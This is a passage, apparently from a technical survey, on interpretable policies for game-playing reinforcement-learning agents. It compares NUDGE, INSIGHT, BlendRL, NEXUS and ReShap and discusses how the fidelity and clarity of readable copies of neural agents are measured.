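| Pong | 384 | 2 | 0 | 21 | 21 |
| Seaquest | 2,244 | 18 | 0 | 2,580 | 2,580 |
| Space Invaders | 1,914 | 35 | 0 | 1,820 | 1,820 |

In all seven games, the researchers could remove every decision point without lowering the score, leaving a fixed sequence of joystick actions that doesn't depend on the screen. The result was the same with the smaller codes and with agents trained by another algorithm, R2D2, which scored far higher in some games. The R2D2 agents for Seaquest earned more than 380,000 points, and the state machines copied from them still needed no observations.

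### What the pruned machines show

The pruned machines show that the agents did not need to look at the screen, but not that they ignored it. Danesh and colleagues compare such an agent to a driver who chooses between two equally good routes by checking whether the temperature is odd or even. The driver's choice depends on the temperature, but always taking the same route would work just as well. Pruning deliberately changes the policy, so the pruned machine is not a faithful copy of the agent.

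The result depends heavily on the deterministic setting. Without sticky actions, replaying a recorded episode gives the same score, even if the agent reacted to everything it saw. The invented Pong selector, for example, compares the heights of ball and paddle in every frame, but it would make the same moves each time, so a recording of them would score the same. The pruning experiment therefore doesn't show whether an agent has memorised a sequence or learned a general skill.

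Danesh and colleagues acknowledge that fixed sequences exist for any deterministic game, but argue that a network need not have learned one. In Ms. Pac-Man, the state machine took most branches only once per episode and repeated no transition more than four times. This is some further evidence of memorisation, since it suggests few general rules. A direct test would be to move the ball or a ghost in the emulator and see whether the original network responds sensibly.

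Determinism also explains why Koul and colleagues' machine for Pong could play without memory, while the pruned one plays without screen input. When a game always unfolds the same way, each frame identifies the current step and the step count identifies the frame, so a policy can rely on either. This also helps explain how the memoryless machine could play perfectly from single frames, even though they don't show where the ball is heading.

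The method can detect when observations matter. Danesh and colleagues also applied it to three control tasks with random starting conditions, and decision points remained in all three. For CartPole, pruning left a four-state machine that achieves a perfect score. It mostly alternates between pushing left and pushing right, and switches from left to right when the pole's velocity passes a threshold. For Lunar Lander, the harder task of landing a spacecraft, at least 184 decision points remained, too many to describe the policy briefly.

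Atari games with randomness proved too difficult. The machines consisted mostly of separate chains of states, with little overlap between episodes. Danesh and colleagues suggest that the quantising or simplifying steps may be inadequate. They also suggest that the agents may store many move sequences and follow whichever best fits the current frame. If so, no faithful machine could be small, because the agent would have no compact set of rules to extract.

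## Training readable rules directly, with or without a neural part

The trees and state machines in the previous section copy an already trained agent. A readable policy can also learn directly from the game's reward. This is difficult with ordinary rules, because changing one condition can change the agent's behaviour abruptly, whereas a neural network improves through many small adjustments. The four methods in this section therefore all involve a neural network, but they use it differently, and the rules explain less of the agent's behaviour when a network does more during play. NUDGE uses a network to find promising rules, and INSIGHT trains one alongside a formula. BlendRL averages a network's output with that of the rules, and NEXUS uses rules to choose which of several networks controls the joystick.

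### NUDGE: a network guides the search for rules

Delfosse, Dhami and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable and Explainable Logical Policies via Neurally Guided Symbolic Abstraction*, introduced NUDGE, whose policy is a list of weighted logic rules. They illustrate it with GetOut, a small platform game in which the player fetches a key and takes it to a door while avoiding an enemy. One of the rules is:

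`right(agent) :- type(O1, agent), type(O2, key), not has_key(O1), on_right(O2, O1)`

The part before `:-` is the action, and the part after it lists the conditions. The player should go right if it does not have the key and the key is to its right.

NUDGE learns such rules in four steps:

1. Researchers train an ordinary neural agent on the game's object lists.
2. A program starts with very simple rules for each action and creates new ones by adding one condition at a time.
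3. It scores each new rule by how well the rule agrees with the neural agent, keeps the best few and extends them again.
4. The surviving rules get random weights, and the agent learns better weights by playing.

The score in the third step is

$$\text{score}(R) = \frac{1}{N(R)}\sum_{s} \pi_\theta(s)\cdot\pi_R(s),$$

where $\pi_\theta(s)$ is the list of probabilities that the neural agent gives to the actions in situation $s$, and $\pi_R(s)$ is the list that rule $R$ would give on its own. The dot means multiplying the two probabilities for each action and adding up the results. Suppose the neural agent gives RIGHT 0.8 and LEFT 0.2. A rule that gives RIGHT 0.7 and LEFT 0.3 gets 0.56 + 0.06 = 0.62 in this situation, while a rule with the reverse preference gets only 0.24 + 0.14 = 0.38. $N(R)$ measures how often the rule's conditions hold. Dividing by it prevents a very general rule, such as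 "jump if there is an enemy anywhere", from scoring well just because it applies nearly all the time.

Only the search for rules copies the network. The weights come from the game's reward, so the finished policy may make different decisions and cannot count as an explanation of the network.

### From a rule to an action probability

Like GRAIL, NUDGE uses a function to give each condition a value between 0 and 1, so that it can learn weights by small adjustments. The value for "close to the enemy", for example, depends on the distance between the two objects. NUDGE then multiplies the values of all the conditions in a rule, so a single value near 0 brings the rule's result close to 0. If several rules lead to the same action, NUDGE combines their results with a smooth maximum.

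The researchers published five rules for GetOut with their learned weights. Suppose the player doesn't have the key, which is probably to the right (0.9), and the enemy is some way off, so "close" has a value of 0.1. The two rules about going to the door contribute nothing because they require the player to have the key. The other three give the following scores.

| Rule | Weight | Value of its conditions | Score |
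|---|---|---|---|
| Go right to get the key | 0.291 | 0.9 | 0.262 |
| Jump if the enemy is close | 0.574 | 0.1 | 0.057 |
| Go left to get the key | 0.315 | 0.1 | 0.032 |

The fourth action, standing still, has no rule and scores 0. NUDGE turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function,

$$p(a) = \frac{e^{\text{score}(a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\text{score}(a')}}.$$

For RIGHT this gives 1.30 / 4.39, or about 30 percent. Jumping gets 24 percent, LEFT 23.5 percent and standing still 23 percent. RIGHT is the most likely action, and a person can trace this to a single rule, but its lead is small. With four actions and scores of at most about 1, no action can get more than about 48 percent under this formula. An agent that samples its moves from these probabilities would therefore often choose an action that the strongest rule does not support.

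Training learns the weights with the help of a second network, which estimates how much reward to expect from each situation. If a move turns out better than that estimate, training raises the weights of the rules that made it more likely. In Loot, a game about opening chests with matching keys, agents with learned weights averaged 5.66. Agents with the same rules but equal weights averaged 0.51, no better than random play at 0.57. Someone who reads the rules without their weights could therefore badly misjudge what the agent will do.

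The rules' labels also need checking. The researchers added them for clarity, to describe each rule's purpose. In their fish game, the player should eat smaller fish and avoid bigger ones, but one published rule labelled "up to eat" applies when the other fish is bigger than the player.

Short rules are easy to adapt by hand. In a variant of the fish game where colour decides which fish are safe to eat, the researchers replaced the condition "is bigger" with "same colour" without further training. The edited agent averaged 3.26, while the neural agent, which can't be edited this way, averaged −0.37.

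There is much less evidence from Atari. Delfosse and colleagues demonstrated the guided search only on GetOut, Loot and the fish game, which they had adapted to require logical reasoning. For the two Atari games they tested, experts wrote the rules and NUDGE learned only the weights. It scored 6,259 in Asterix, better than a DQN agent, and 21.4 in Freeway, about the same as DQN. The Freeway result is not very informative, since Koul and colleagues' state machine scored 21 without using any input from the screen.

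### INSIGHT: a formula over learned coordinates

NUDGE needs a list of objects and a function for every condition. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *End-to-End Neuro-Symbolic Reinforcement Learning with Textual Explanations*, tried to reduce this work with INSIGHT, which learns the objects' coordinates from the screen and chooses actions with a mathematical formula. Its training works as follows:

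1. A trained deep agent plays the game while a program saves 10,000 frames.
2. FastSAM, a general-purpose segmentation model, outlines the objects in every tenth frame, and a tracking model called DeAOT follows them through the frames in between.
3. A small convolutional network learns from these results. Its input is the last four frames, and it predicts which objects are present, where they are and how large they are.
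4. Two policies then train at the same time. A neural policy plays the game using the convolutional network's internal values. The formula receives only the predicted coordinates and learns to copy the neural policy's action probabilities.

INSIGHT uses the large segmentation model only to prepare the training data. When playing Pong, it takes about 2 milliseconds per decision, compared with 50 for a version that finds objects with SPACE.

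The quality of the outlines varies between games. The F-score against OCAtari's object lists was 97.5 percent in Pong and 86.5 percent in Space Invaders, but only 46.5 percent in Ms. Pac-Man, where the models found nearly all the listed objects but also outlined many things that OCAtari does not count as objects.

To build the formula, INSIGHT uses a special network called an equation learner. An ordinary network passes weighted sums through the same simple function everywhere, whereas an equation learner uses a mixture of squares, cubes, products and sums. Anyone can therefore write out the trained network as an equation. The full training objective is

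$$L = L_{PPO} + L_{copy} + \lambda_{reg} L_{reg} + \lambda_{cnn} L_{cnn},$$

where $L_{PPO}$ trains the neural policy on the reward and $L_{copy}$ measures how far the formula's action probabilities are from the neural policy's. $L_{reg}$ pushes small weights in the formula towards zero so that terms drop out, and $L_{cnn}$ keeps the coordinates close to those from the segmentation model.

The table shows average returns after 10 million training steps with three random seeds. The third column is for a neural network that learned to play from predicted coordinates without a second policy.

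| Game | INSIGHT | Deep agent | Network with coordinates | NUDGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 20.9 | 20.4 | 19.8 | −7.2 |
| Beam Rider | 3,828 | 3,868 | 1,614 | – |
| Enduro | 844 | 677 | 934 | 2.4 |
| Q*bert | 16,979 | 17,879 | 13,269 | – |
| Space Invaders | 1,233 | 1,185 | 718 | 80 |
| Seaquest | 2,666 | 1,805 | 1,411 | 0 |
| Breakout | 410 | 260 | 357 | 3.4 |
| Freeway | 32.7 | 28.7 | 32.4 | 21.4 |
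| Ms. Pac-Man | 3,043 | 2,737 | 2,257 | – |

INSIGHT roughly matched or beat the deep agent in all nine games, although some results varied a lot between training runs. In Enduro, for instance, the deep agent's standard deviation was larger than its average. The NUDGE figures are probably lower than that method could achieve, because in every game except Freeway, Luo and colleagues obtained them by adapting rules originally written for Asterix.

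In every game except Enduro, the formula also outscored the network that learned from coordinates. A network is at least as flexible as a short formula, so the difference probably comes from training. A good policy may be possible to express in coordinates but hard to discover from them, which would explain why it helps to have a neural policy explore the game first.

A person who reads the formula's coordinates as the objects' true positions could misread the policy. Training on the reward made these coordinates more accurate in most games, but in Freeway their average error was still about 15 percent of the screen's width or height, and in Breakout it rose from 2.5 to 5.4 percent. The coordinates could also carry information other than position, because a network computes them from the whole screen and training adjusts that network to help the formula copy the neural policy.

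### How readable the formula is

Luo and colleagues printed the whole policy for Pong. It consists of six formulas, two each for staying put, moving up and moving down. One of those for moving up is

$$0.23p_1^2 + 0.59p_1p_2 + 0.4p_2^2 + 0.11p_2 - 1.5p_4^2 - 3.6p_4 + 0.068o_3 + 1.1,$$

where $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_4$ are the vertical positions of the player's paddle in the first, second and latest of the four frames, and $o_3$ is the position of the opponent's paddle in the third. The positions run from 0 at the top of the screen to 1 at the bottom.

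Every quantity in this formula has a name, and a person could compute the result with a pocket calculator. Understanding it is harder. If the paddle is not moving, $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_4$ are all equal to some position $p$, and the formula reduces to

$$-0.28p^2 - 3.49p + 0.068o_3 + 1.1.$$

The score for UP therefore falls as the paddle gets lower, and it doesn't depend on the ball. But the paddle's movement depends on how this score compares with the other five, and some of those formulas have more than 20 terms. The trained formulas play well, but they are much harder for a person to follow than the invented Pong selector from the first section, which has three leaves and uses one difference.

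The researchers used GPT-4 to translate the formulas into plain language. Given only the equations, it produced generalities, such as that the policy was complex. The researchers then added a description of the game and the coordinates, and had GPT-4 explain how the coordinates determine intermediate quantities, then how those determine the action scores, before writing a summary. To explain a single decision, they also supplied the current coordinates, the chosen action and the gradients, which measure how strongly a small change in each coordinate would affect the action's probability.

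For Pong, GPT-4 correctly identified the influential coordinates and concluded that the chosen action depended more on the opponent's paddle than on the ball. But it got the movement of the player's own paddle wrong, possibly because the predicted coordinates fluctuated. It also claimed that the agent was less likely to move up when its paddle was already rising. This followed from one intermediate quantity, but the effect on another was hard to determine. Luo and colleagues gave only examples for Pong and did not measure how often such explanations are right. Readers who cannot follow the formula cannot check a fluent explanation against it, so they may miss an error that an expert would find.

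### BlendRL: averaging the rules with a network

INSIGHT stops using its neural policy once the formula has learned from it. BlendRL, which Hikaru Shindo and colleagues presented in 2025, keeps its neural policy because logic rules work well for goals such as reaching a ladder but poorly for fast reactions such as dodging a thrown object.

Shindo and colleagues' GRAIL paper describes the design as having two policies with different inputs. The neural policy takes the latest frames as pixels, while the logic policy takes a list of objects and applies weighted rules like those of NUDGE. A blending module uses the relations between objects to set how much influence each policy has. All three parts train together with PPO. People write the functions behind the conditions, unlike in GRAIL.

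If β is the weight of the neural policy, the probability of an action is

$$\pi(a) = \beta\,\pi_{neural}(a) + (1-\beta)\,\pi_{logic}(a).$$

An invented example shows what can happen when the two disagree. Let β be 0.7.

| Policy | LEFT | RIGHT |
|---|---|---|
| Neural | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Logic | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Combined | 0.41 | 0.59 |

The combined probability of RIGHT is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.59, so RIGHT is the more probable action even though the rules strongly favour LEFT. The neural policy contributes 0.56 of this and the rules 0.03, so the rules explain almost nothing about this decision. They do explain why LEFT has a probability of 0.41 instead of 0.2. With the same two policies, LEFT would be more probable only if β were below about 0.57.

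A person can understand such a decision only in part. If the software displays β along with the rules, the person can see that the network overrode the rules. If the blending module is also readable, the person may learn that the network takes over when an enemy is near. But the person still can't read why the network favors RIGHT, because that is encoded in its weights.

Rules can also be misleading when they agree with the action, because agreement doesn't show that the rules determined it. Suppose the neural policy gives LEFT 0.9 instead of 0.2. LEFT now wins with 0.9, and the rules appear to explain it. But the neural policy alone contributes 0.63, so LEFT would have won even with no support from the rules.

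The neural policy's access to pixels also gives BlendRL a side channel, so overwriting a concept is an unreliable test of whether it matters. In the original example, someone might change a concept so that the rules favour RIGHT instead of LEFT. If β does not change, the most probable action is RIGHT both before and after, and the concept wrongly appears not to matter.

One remedy would be to count, over many frames of play, how often removing the rules changes the chosen action and how often removing the network does. If removing the rules rarely changes the action, they explain little of the agent's behavior. The balance could also vary within a game. The rules could determine most moves in calm moments, and the network could determine most moves close to an enemy, which is often where the player loses a life and where people most want an explanation.

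### NEXUS: rules that choose between neural skills

BlendRL uses both its rules and its neural network to choose each joystick action. Emunds, Blüml and colleagues (2026) give the rules and the network separate roles in *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making*. In their method, NEXUS, readable rules choose a skill, such as surfacing for air, and a neural network trained for that skill moves the joystick. The rules choose again at every step, so the agent can switch skills at any time.

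For Seaquest, the rules are short enough to state in full:

1. If oxygen is low or the submarine has collected all the divers, surface.
2. Otherwise, if an enemy is close, fight.
3. Otherwise, if a diver is available, rescue it.
4. Otherwise, fight.

Each skill has its own reward. The fighting network, for example, gets a reward of 1 when the game score rises and -1 when the submarine loses a life. All the skills learn from every step of play, including steps when another skill was in control. This is possible because the method uses an algorithm related to DQN that can learn the value of actions from another policy's experience.

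The researchers also tested two other versions. In one, a neural network chooses the skill without any rules. The other is partly readable: rules determine which skills are allowed, and a network picks the one with the highest expected reward. In Seaquest, where fighting is always allowed, this second version spent about 20 percent of steps rescuing divers and 7 percent surfacing. Returns fell noticeably when the researchers replaced the network's choice among several allowed skills with a random one, so the learned choice matters, and the rules do not explain it.

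### What the size figures count

Emunds and colleagues compared the size of their rules for Seaquest with a set of NUDGE rules for the same game.

| Policy | Rules | Conditions in total | Average checks per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| NUDGE | 16 | 46 | 23.56 |
| NEXUS with rules only | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| NEXUS, mixed version | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |

The difference is large, but the two sets of rules produce different kinds of output. A NUDGE rule for Seaquest selects a joystick action. One fires left if a visible enemy is to the left at the same depth and the submarine is facing left. A NEXUS rule selects only a skill, such as "fight", and a three-layer neural network controls the steering and the timing of shots. The NEXUS figures exclude all of its skill networks, as the researchers acknowledge.

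If the submarine runs into a missile, the NEXUS rules may show that it was fighting because an enemy was within 40 pixels and it had enough oxygen. They cannot show why it steered into the missile's path. The fighting skill's reward shows only what the network was supposed to learn.

The average number of checks also depends on assumptions. Emunds and colleagues gave every possible path through the rules the same weight, so the figures do not reflect how often each path occurs in play. NUDGE evaluates all its rules and combines the results according to their weights, as in the GetOut example, so retracing a decision exactly would require checking all 46 conditions and doing the arithmetic. Emunds and colleagues instead assumed that a reader goes through the rules from top to bottom and stops at the first one that applies, which makes their figure of 23.56 too low for NUDGE. The figure of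 3 for NEXUS covers only the first half of a decision.

### Returns, goals and simplified games

The researchers trained NEXUS on a fast reimplementation of the Atari games, with object lists as input, for 200 million frames and with six random seeds. They measured the return and the progress towards the goal given in the game's manual. In Seaquest, progress is the number of divers collected. They then tested the agents, without further training, on a version of the game with no enemies. A later section covers the general use of simplified games to test for faulty strategies. The table shows the averages for Seaquest. PQN is the neural method that NEXUS builds on.

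| Agent | Return | Divers | Return, no enemies | Divers, no enemies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 915 | 6.7 | 0 | 4.7 |
| PQN | 1,361 | 4.8 | 0 | 4.0 |
| NEXUS, neural choice | 2,101 | 9.2 | 0 | 6.7 |
| NEXUS, rules only | 2,229 | 12.4 | 9,417 | 41.0 |
| NEXUS, mixed | 2,186 | 10.8 | 2,483 | 15.3 |
| NUDGE | 47 | 4.1 | 113 | 7.3 |
| BlendRL | 2,139 | 15.8 | 24,756 | 55.6 |

The benefit of the rules is clearest in the game without enemies. PPO and PQN had learned to earn points mainly by shooting, so they scored 0 when there was nothing to shoot. The version of NEXUS with a neural choice of skills also scored 0, although it had the same kinds of skills as the other versions. With rules, the agent stopped fighting whenever a diver was available and collected 41 divers.

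For Kangaroo, the researchers report progress towards the top platform as a percentage of the level. The figure can exceed 100%, presumably because some agents continue into the next level.

| Agent | Return | Progress (%) | Return, no enemies | Progress, no enemies (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 550 | 33.3 | 150 | 33.3 |
| PQN | 950 | 47.3 | 339 | 40.5 |
| NEXUS, neural choice | 1,889 | 70.6 | 551 | 58.9 |
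| NEXUS, rules only | 1,030 | 83.8 | 449 | 52.0 |
| NEXUS, mixed | 909 | 85.6 | 675 | 72.1 |
| NUDGE | 1,522 | 110.0 | 1,967 | 101.7 |
| BlendRL | 1,956 | 101.7 | 1,944 | 118.3 |

In Kangaroo, NEXUS again made more progress than PPO and PQN in the normal game, but it did worse when the enemies were removed. Some drop in return is expected because the agent can no longer earn points by hitting monkeys, so progress is the fairer measure. With rules only, progress fell from 83.8 to 52.0 percent, which does not fit the paper's description of the drops in Kangaroo as small. Readable rules for choosing a skill cannot help if the skill fails in an unfamiliar situation.

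BlendRL had a higher average than rules-only NEXUS in seven of the eight columns, and NUDGE did in all four Kangaroo columns. Emunds and colleagues attribute both methods' strong results on simplified games to their detailed hand-written rules. BlendRL's Seaquest averages are also very uncertain. Without enemies, its average return was 24,756, with a standard deviation of 29,438.

Extra rewards alone are evidently not enough to explain the advantage of NEXUS over PPO and PQN. The researchers gave PQN the same kinds of rewards in three ways, including one that switched between them according to the NEXUS rules. All three versions scored far below NEXUS, usually because they learned one skill and neglected the others. The comparison does not show how well NEXUS would do with poorly chosen rewards.

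### What each method needs and what it leaves unexplained

| Method | What a person can read | What people or a language model supply | What remains hard to understand |
|---|---|---|---|
| NUDGE | Weighted rules for each action | Object lists, functions for the conditions and, for Atari, the rules | The combined effect of many weighted rules |
| INSIGHT | A formula for each action | Frames from a trained agent, object names and text explanations | Long formulas and possibly inaccurate coordinates |
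| BlendRL | The rules and, if displayed, the weight β | Object lists, rules and functions for the conditions | Any decision that the neural policy dominates |
| NEXUS | Why the agent chose a skill, and the skill's reward | Object lists, skills, rewards and rules | How the agent carries out the skill |

Language models reduce the work of writing rules, but people still have to correct the results. For NEXUS, Emunds and colleagues had GPT-4o propose the skills, rewards and rules from the game's manual. Of the ten components they list for Seaquest and Kangaroo, they changed the content of nine, not just the programming. In Seaquest, GPT-4o had given avoiding obstacles the highest priority. The researchers dropped this skill, added a life-loss penalty to the reward for fighting, and gave surfacing the highest priority instead. They also set the distance at which an enemy counts as close. Their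 claim that NEXUS avoids the hand-written functions of NUDGE and BlendRL is only partly right, because somebody still has to define "enemy close" and "oxygen low".

INSIGHT needs the least knowledge of the individual game, and its policy is the hardest of the four to read as a whole. NUDGE needs the most, at least for Atari, and its individual rules are the clearest. These differences are probably related, because a person chose NUDGE's conditions, such as "same depth as the enemy", to be easy to understand, whereas INSIGHT's training can use any combination of coordinates that helps it match the neural policy.

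The methods also suit different questions. A person can use NEXUS to find out why the submarine surfaced, and NUDGE to find out why it fired left. INSIGHT can provide an exact calculation for any move, but not necessarily a reason a person would recognise. With BlendRL, the explanation depends on how much weight the rules had at that moment.

Overwriting a concept works best with NUDGE, where the action depends only on named conditions. In NEXUS, the only reliable effect is on the choice of skill. If a person sets the oxygen level to "low", the first rule selects surfacing. But the skill networks also receive the object list, which includes the oxygen level, so the new value may also change how the surfacing network steers, and no readable rule would explain that change.

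## Measuring fidelity and clarity

Researchers need several measures of fidelity and clarity. One copy of an agent can choose the same action as the original more often than another copy does, yet earn a lower return. Clarity is easy to overstate, since a person may be able to follow every condition in a decision tree without learning anything about how the agent plays.

### One agent, two copies

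Suppose an agent makes 1,000 decisions in an episode. Forty are critical, meaning the agent earns a point only if it chooses the right action. The other 960 don't affect the score. The agent gets all 40 critical decisions right. Copy A differs from the agent only in 30 of the critical decisions, and copy B only in 150 of the others.

| | Copy A | Copy B |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions that match the agent's | 970 | 850 |
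| Agreement | 97% | 85% |
| Critical decisions that match | 10 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Return (the agent earns 40) | 10 | 40 |

A agrees with the agent more often than B does, but it loses three quarters of the points. B is more useful for understanding how the agent earns its points, because A is wrong about most of the decisions that earn them. But if the agent's paddle twitches while the ball is far away and B's paddle stays still, B won't help explain the twitching. B still earns the full return, so its score doesn't reflect this difference.

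The same problem has occurred in robotics. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026) compared four models that learned by imitation to control a cheap robot arm. With more training data, the error between their actions and those in unseen recordings fell, and they succeeded more often. One model went from 1 success in 40 attempts after 12 training episodes to 37 in 40 after 100. But among versions trained on the same episodes, those with smaller errors did not succeed more often. The error mostly reflected how much data a model had learned from, so it was little help in choosing between models trained on the same data.

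### Four measures for a copy

Anyone who presents a copy as an explanation should report its agreement with the original agent, but also whether the disagreements matter. One way is to weight each situation $s$ by the cost of an error:

$$\text{weighted agreement} = \frac{\sum_{s\,:\,\text{same action}} w(s)}{\sum_s w(s)}.$$

In the invented episode, a critical decision has a weight of 1 and a harmless one a weight of 0. Copy A then gets 10/40, or 25 percent, and copy B gets 100 percent. For a real agent, VIPER's weight would serve, but it is based on the worst action. A more exact cost uses the copy's actual choice:

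$$c(s) = Q(s, a_{agent}) - Q(s, a_{copy}).$$

The cost also depends on which situations are used. If the $Q$ values are exact and later rewards count in full, the costs in the copy's own episodes add up, on average, to the difference between the two returns. Costs measured there therefore give the same information as the returns, plus where the points were lost. In the agent's episodes, the cost shows which of the agent's important decisions the copy gets wrong. A negative cost means the copy chose a better action than the agent did, but this difference still lowers its fidelity.

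The third measure is the return when the copy controls the game. It tests whether small errors build up, which agreement on recorded frames cannot show.

The fourth is behaviour in altered states, which can expose a copy that only replays a memorised sequence of moves. A researcher can move the ball in the emulator and query both policies again. If the agent changes its action in 60 of 100 altered frames and the copy makes the same change in only 20 of those 60, the copy misses much of what the agent responds to. Researchers can also modify whole games and test people on them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) had each participant play one of 15 Atari games for 15 minutes, then a modified version for another 15.

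### Computer time and file size as measures of clarity

Tests with people are slow and expensive, so Kohler and colleagues looked for measures of clarity that a computer can take. They started from "simulatability", the idea that a policy is interpretable if a person can work out its actions by hand. One version concerns the effort of working out a single action, which they approximated with the computer's time per decision. The other concerns the effort of reading the whole policy, which they approximated with the program's size in bytes.

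Their protocol has three steps:

1. Take trained neural networks from a public collection.
2. Copy each one into simpler policies by imitation, using plain recordings, DAgger, or DAgger with VIPER's weights.
3. Rewrite every copy as a plain Python program, run it, and measure its time, size and return.

The third step, which they call "unfolding", makes different kinds of policy comparable. A machine learning library can hide hundreds of multiplications behind one fast command. In an unfolded program, every multiplication and comparison has its own place in the code. For MountainCar, in which an underpowered car has to get up a hill, a linear policy unfolds into three formulas such as

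$$y_0 = 0.969\,s_0 - 30.830\,s_1 + 0.575,$$

followed by a few lines that pick the action with the largest result. Without unfolding, policies of the same type got nearly the same scores for clarity, however many parameters they had. Kohler and colleagues make a related objection to Bastani and colleagues' verification times and to a comparison in which Luo and colleagues measured the speed of neural networks against that of NUDGE's rules. In both cases, the software differed as well as the policies.

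The study covered 15 types of policy: linear policies, decision trees and oblique trees of five sizes each, and small neural networks of four sizes. An oblique tree can combine several quantities in one condition. The researchers trained about 40,000 policies, but only about 400 played Atari games. These policies used object lists for Breakout, Pong, Space Invaders and Seaquest.

Trees were clearer than neural networks when judged by time, because a decision follows only one path through the tree. But a neural network could be clearer than a tree with a similar number of parameters when judged by size. No type of policy had the best balance of clarity and return in every task, with a tree doing best in Pong and a small neural network in Lunar Lander.

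The length of the object list appears to matter a lot. Pong's list has 20 values, and some simple policies reached the return of 14 needed to count the game as solved. Seaquest's list has 180, and no simple policy reached the required 2,000. Across all the tasks, the number of input values was by far the best predictor of how quickly a good policy could run. Even with the best training method, the Atari copies on average fell short of the networks they imitated.

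These stand-ins leave out some of what makes a policy hard for a person to follow. A computer multiplies two numbers about as fast as it compares them, but a person finds it much easier to check whether 15 is greater than 4 than to multiply 30.830 by a velocity. The stand-ins also leave out whether a variable has a name. A condition on `s[12]` takes the same time and space whether `s[12]` is the height of the ball or an unnamed output of a neural network.

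### Do people find the same policies clear?

Kohler and colleagues did not run a user study. They argue that their results match earlier user studies, in which people found trees easier to understand than formulas and judged models of different sizes differently. Such agreement supports the broad ranking, but it doesn't show that a policy is twice as easy to follow if it runs in half the time.

Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) tested this more directly in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*. They asked 1,000 people to work out by hand what a decision tree, a logistic regression or a small neural network would output for a given input, and then for a slightly changed one. A logistic regression adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability. The researchers also counted the operations a computer would need for the same calculation. In one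 tree, a path of 5 conditions took 17 operations and a path of 10 took 32.

As the number of operations rose, people took longer and made more mistakes, and with the largest networks they could no longer do the task reliably. This supports using computer time as a stand-in for the effort of following one decision. The support for program size is weaker, because nobody had to understand a whole model. The inputs were meaningless invented numbers, so prior knowledge could not affect the results, but the study did not test the effect of good names. Slack and colleagues cite six earlier studies with 900 participants in total, in which more complex rule sets slowed people down but had no significant effect on their accuracy.

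*Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (2023) reports similar evidence for policies that control machines. People predicted the outputs of a tree policy more accurately and in less time than those of a neural network. They were also quicker when using a written paragraph describing the tree than when using the network.

However, working out a single action is a narrow test. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an agent may take thousands of actions to reach a goal, so a person who can predict the next one may still not know what the agent is trying to do. They suggest also asking people to name the agent's goal, or to find a change in the situation that would make the agent act differently. A readable policy suits the task of finding such a change well, because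 a person can change a value and follow the conditions again.

*A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 100 people could identify an agent's goal from explanations of its decisions. The agents were DQNs trained to play Ms. Pac-Man with different rewards for four goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, and losing a life quickly. Participants chose from these four goals, so guessing would be right 25 percent of the time.

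| Explanation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Video of a similar situation from the agent's training | 53.0% |
| Rewards the agent expects over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% |
| Saliency map | 22.5% |

People did better than guessing on every goal only when they saw the videos. The expected rewards helped mainly with the agent whose goal was to lose a life, because it was the only one with negative expected rewards. People's ratings of how well they understood an explanation did not correlate with their accuracy. When they saw descriptions of the next action, their more confident answers were less accurate.

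None of the four explanations was a readable policy, so the percentages cannot be compared with results for trees or rules. But the ratings did not match accuracy, which is a reason for caution about studies that rely on opinions, including the survey in which 19 practitioners rated INTERPRETER's Pong programs.

### ReShap: trees over sixteen unnamed features

Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, measured agreement, return and human performance together. Their method turns a deep agent into a simple policy, called a surrogate, as follows:

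1. The trained agent plays 1,000 episodes, and a program records each situation and the agent's action.
2. A convolutional network reduces the last four frames to 16 numbers.
3. A program calculates how much each number contributes to the agent's decisions.
4. A decision tree, a linear regression and a logistic regression each learn to predict the agent's action from the 16 numbers.

The third step uses Shapley values, which come from game theory. To compute a feature's Shapley value, the program adds the feature to every combination of the other features and averages the change in the output. These values help describe what the agent depends on, but they are not used to train ReShap's surrogates. The surrogates therefore learn by plain imitation from the agent's own episodes, which carries the risk of drift described earlier.

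The researchers ran their tests on two Atari games, Ms. Pac-Man and Road Runner, and the control task Lunar Lander. In Lunar Lander, the inputs are eight physical quantities, such as speed and angle, instead of the 16 features. The table shows each surrogate's return as a percentage of the original agent's.

| Game and agent | Tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man, PPO | about 100 | 74.1 | 64.3 |
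| Ms. Pac-Man, DQN | about 100 | 87.1 | 41.9 |
| Road Runner, PPO | 102.7 | 107.0 | about 0 |
| Road Runner, DQN | 98.9 | 90.5 | about 0 |
| Lunar Lander, PPO | 81.8 | 99.1 | −258.1 |
| Lunar Lander, A2C | 55.0 | 44.9 | −598.8 |
| Lunar Lander, DQN | 45.6 | 198.4 | −1,471.0 |

Linear regression does badly because it treats action numbers as quantities. In one Ms. Pac-Man example, it calculates 6.76 and rounds to action 7. But the numbers are only labels, so action 7 need not be a compromise between actions 6 and 8.

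The table leaves out a third agent in each Atari game, trained with an algorithm called A2C, because it always chose the same action. Any surrogate can copy such an agent perfectly, so 100 percent agreement would not be evidence that the method works.

In Lunar Lander, agreement and return ranked two surrogates of the DQN agent in opposite order. The tree chose the same action as the agent in 78.0 percent of situations and the logistic regression in 73.0 percent, but the logistic regression earned nearly double the agent's return and the tree less than half of it. Qian and colleagues therefore treat return as the main measure and agreement as secondary. That makes sense for choosing a player, but a surrogate that scores almost twice as much as the agent can't be a close copy of its behaviour. The relative returns may also exaggerate the differences, because this DQN agent was one of the weaker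 ones and a crash in Lunar Lander can score below zero.

The unpruned Atari trees kept the agents' returns, but the trees shown in the paper are cut down to three levels of conditions. A person can read a tree that small, but its return could be much lower. The games also had no sticky actions, so the unpruned trees may have benefited from the same situations recurring.

### What a tree over unnamed features explains

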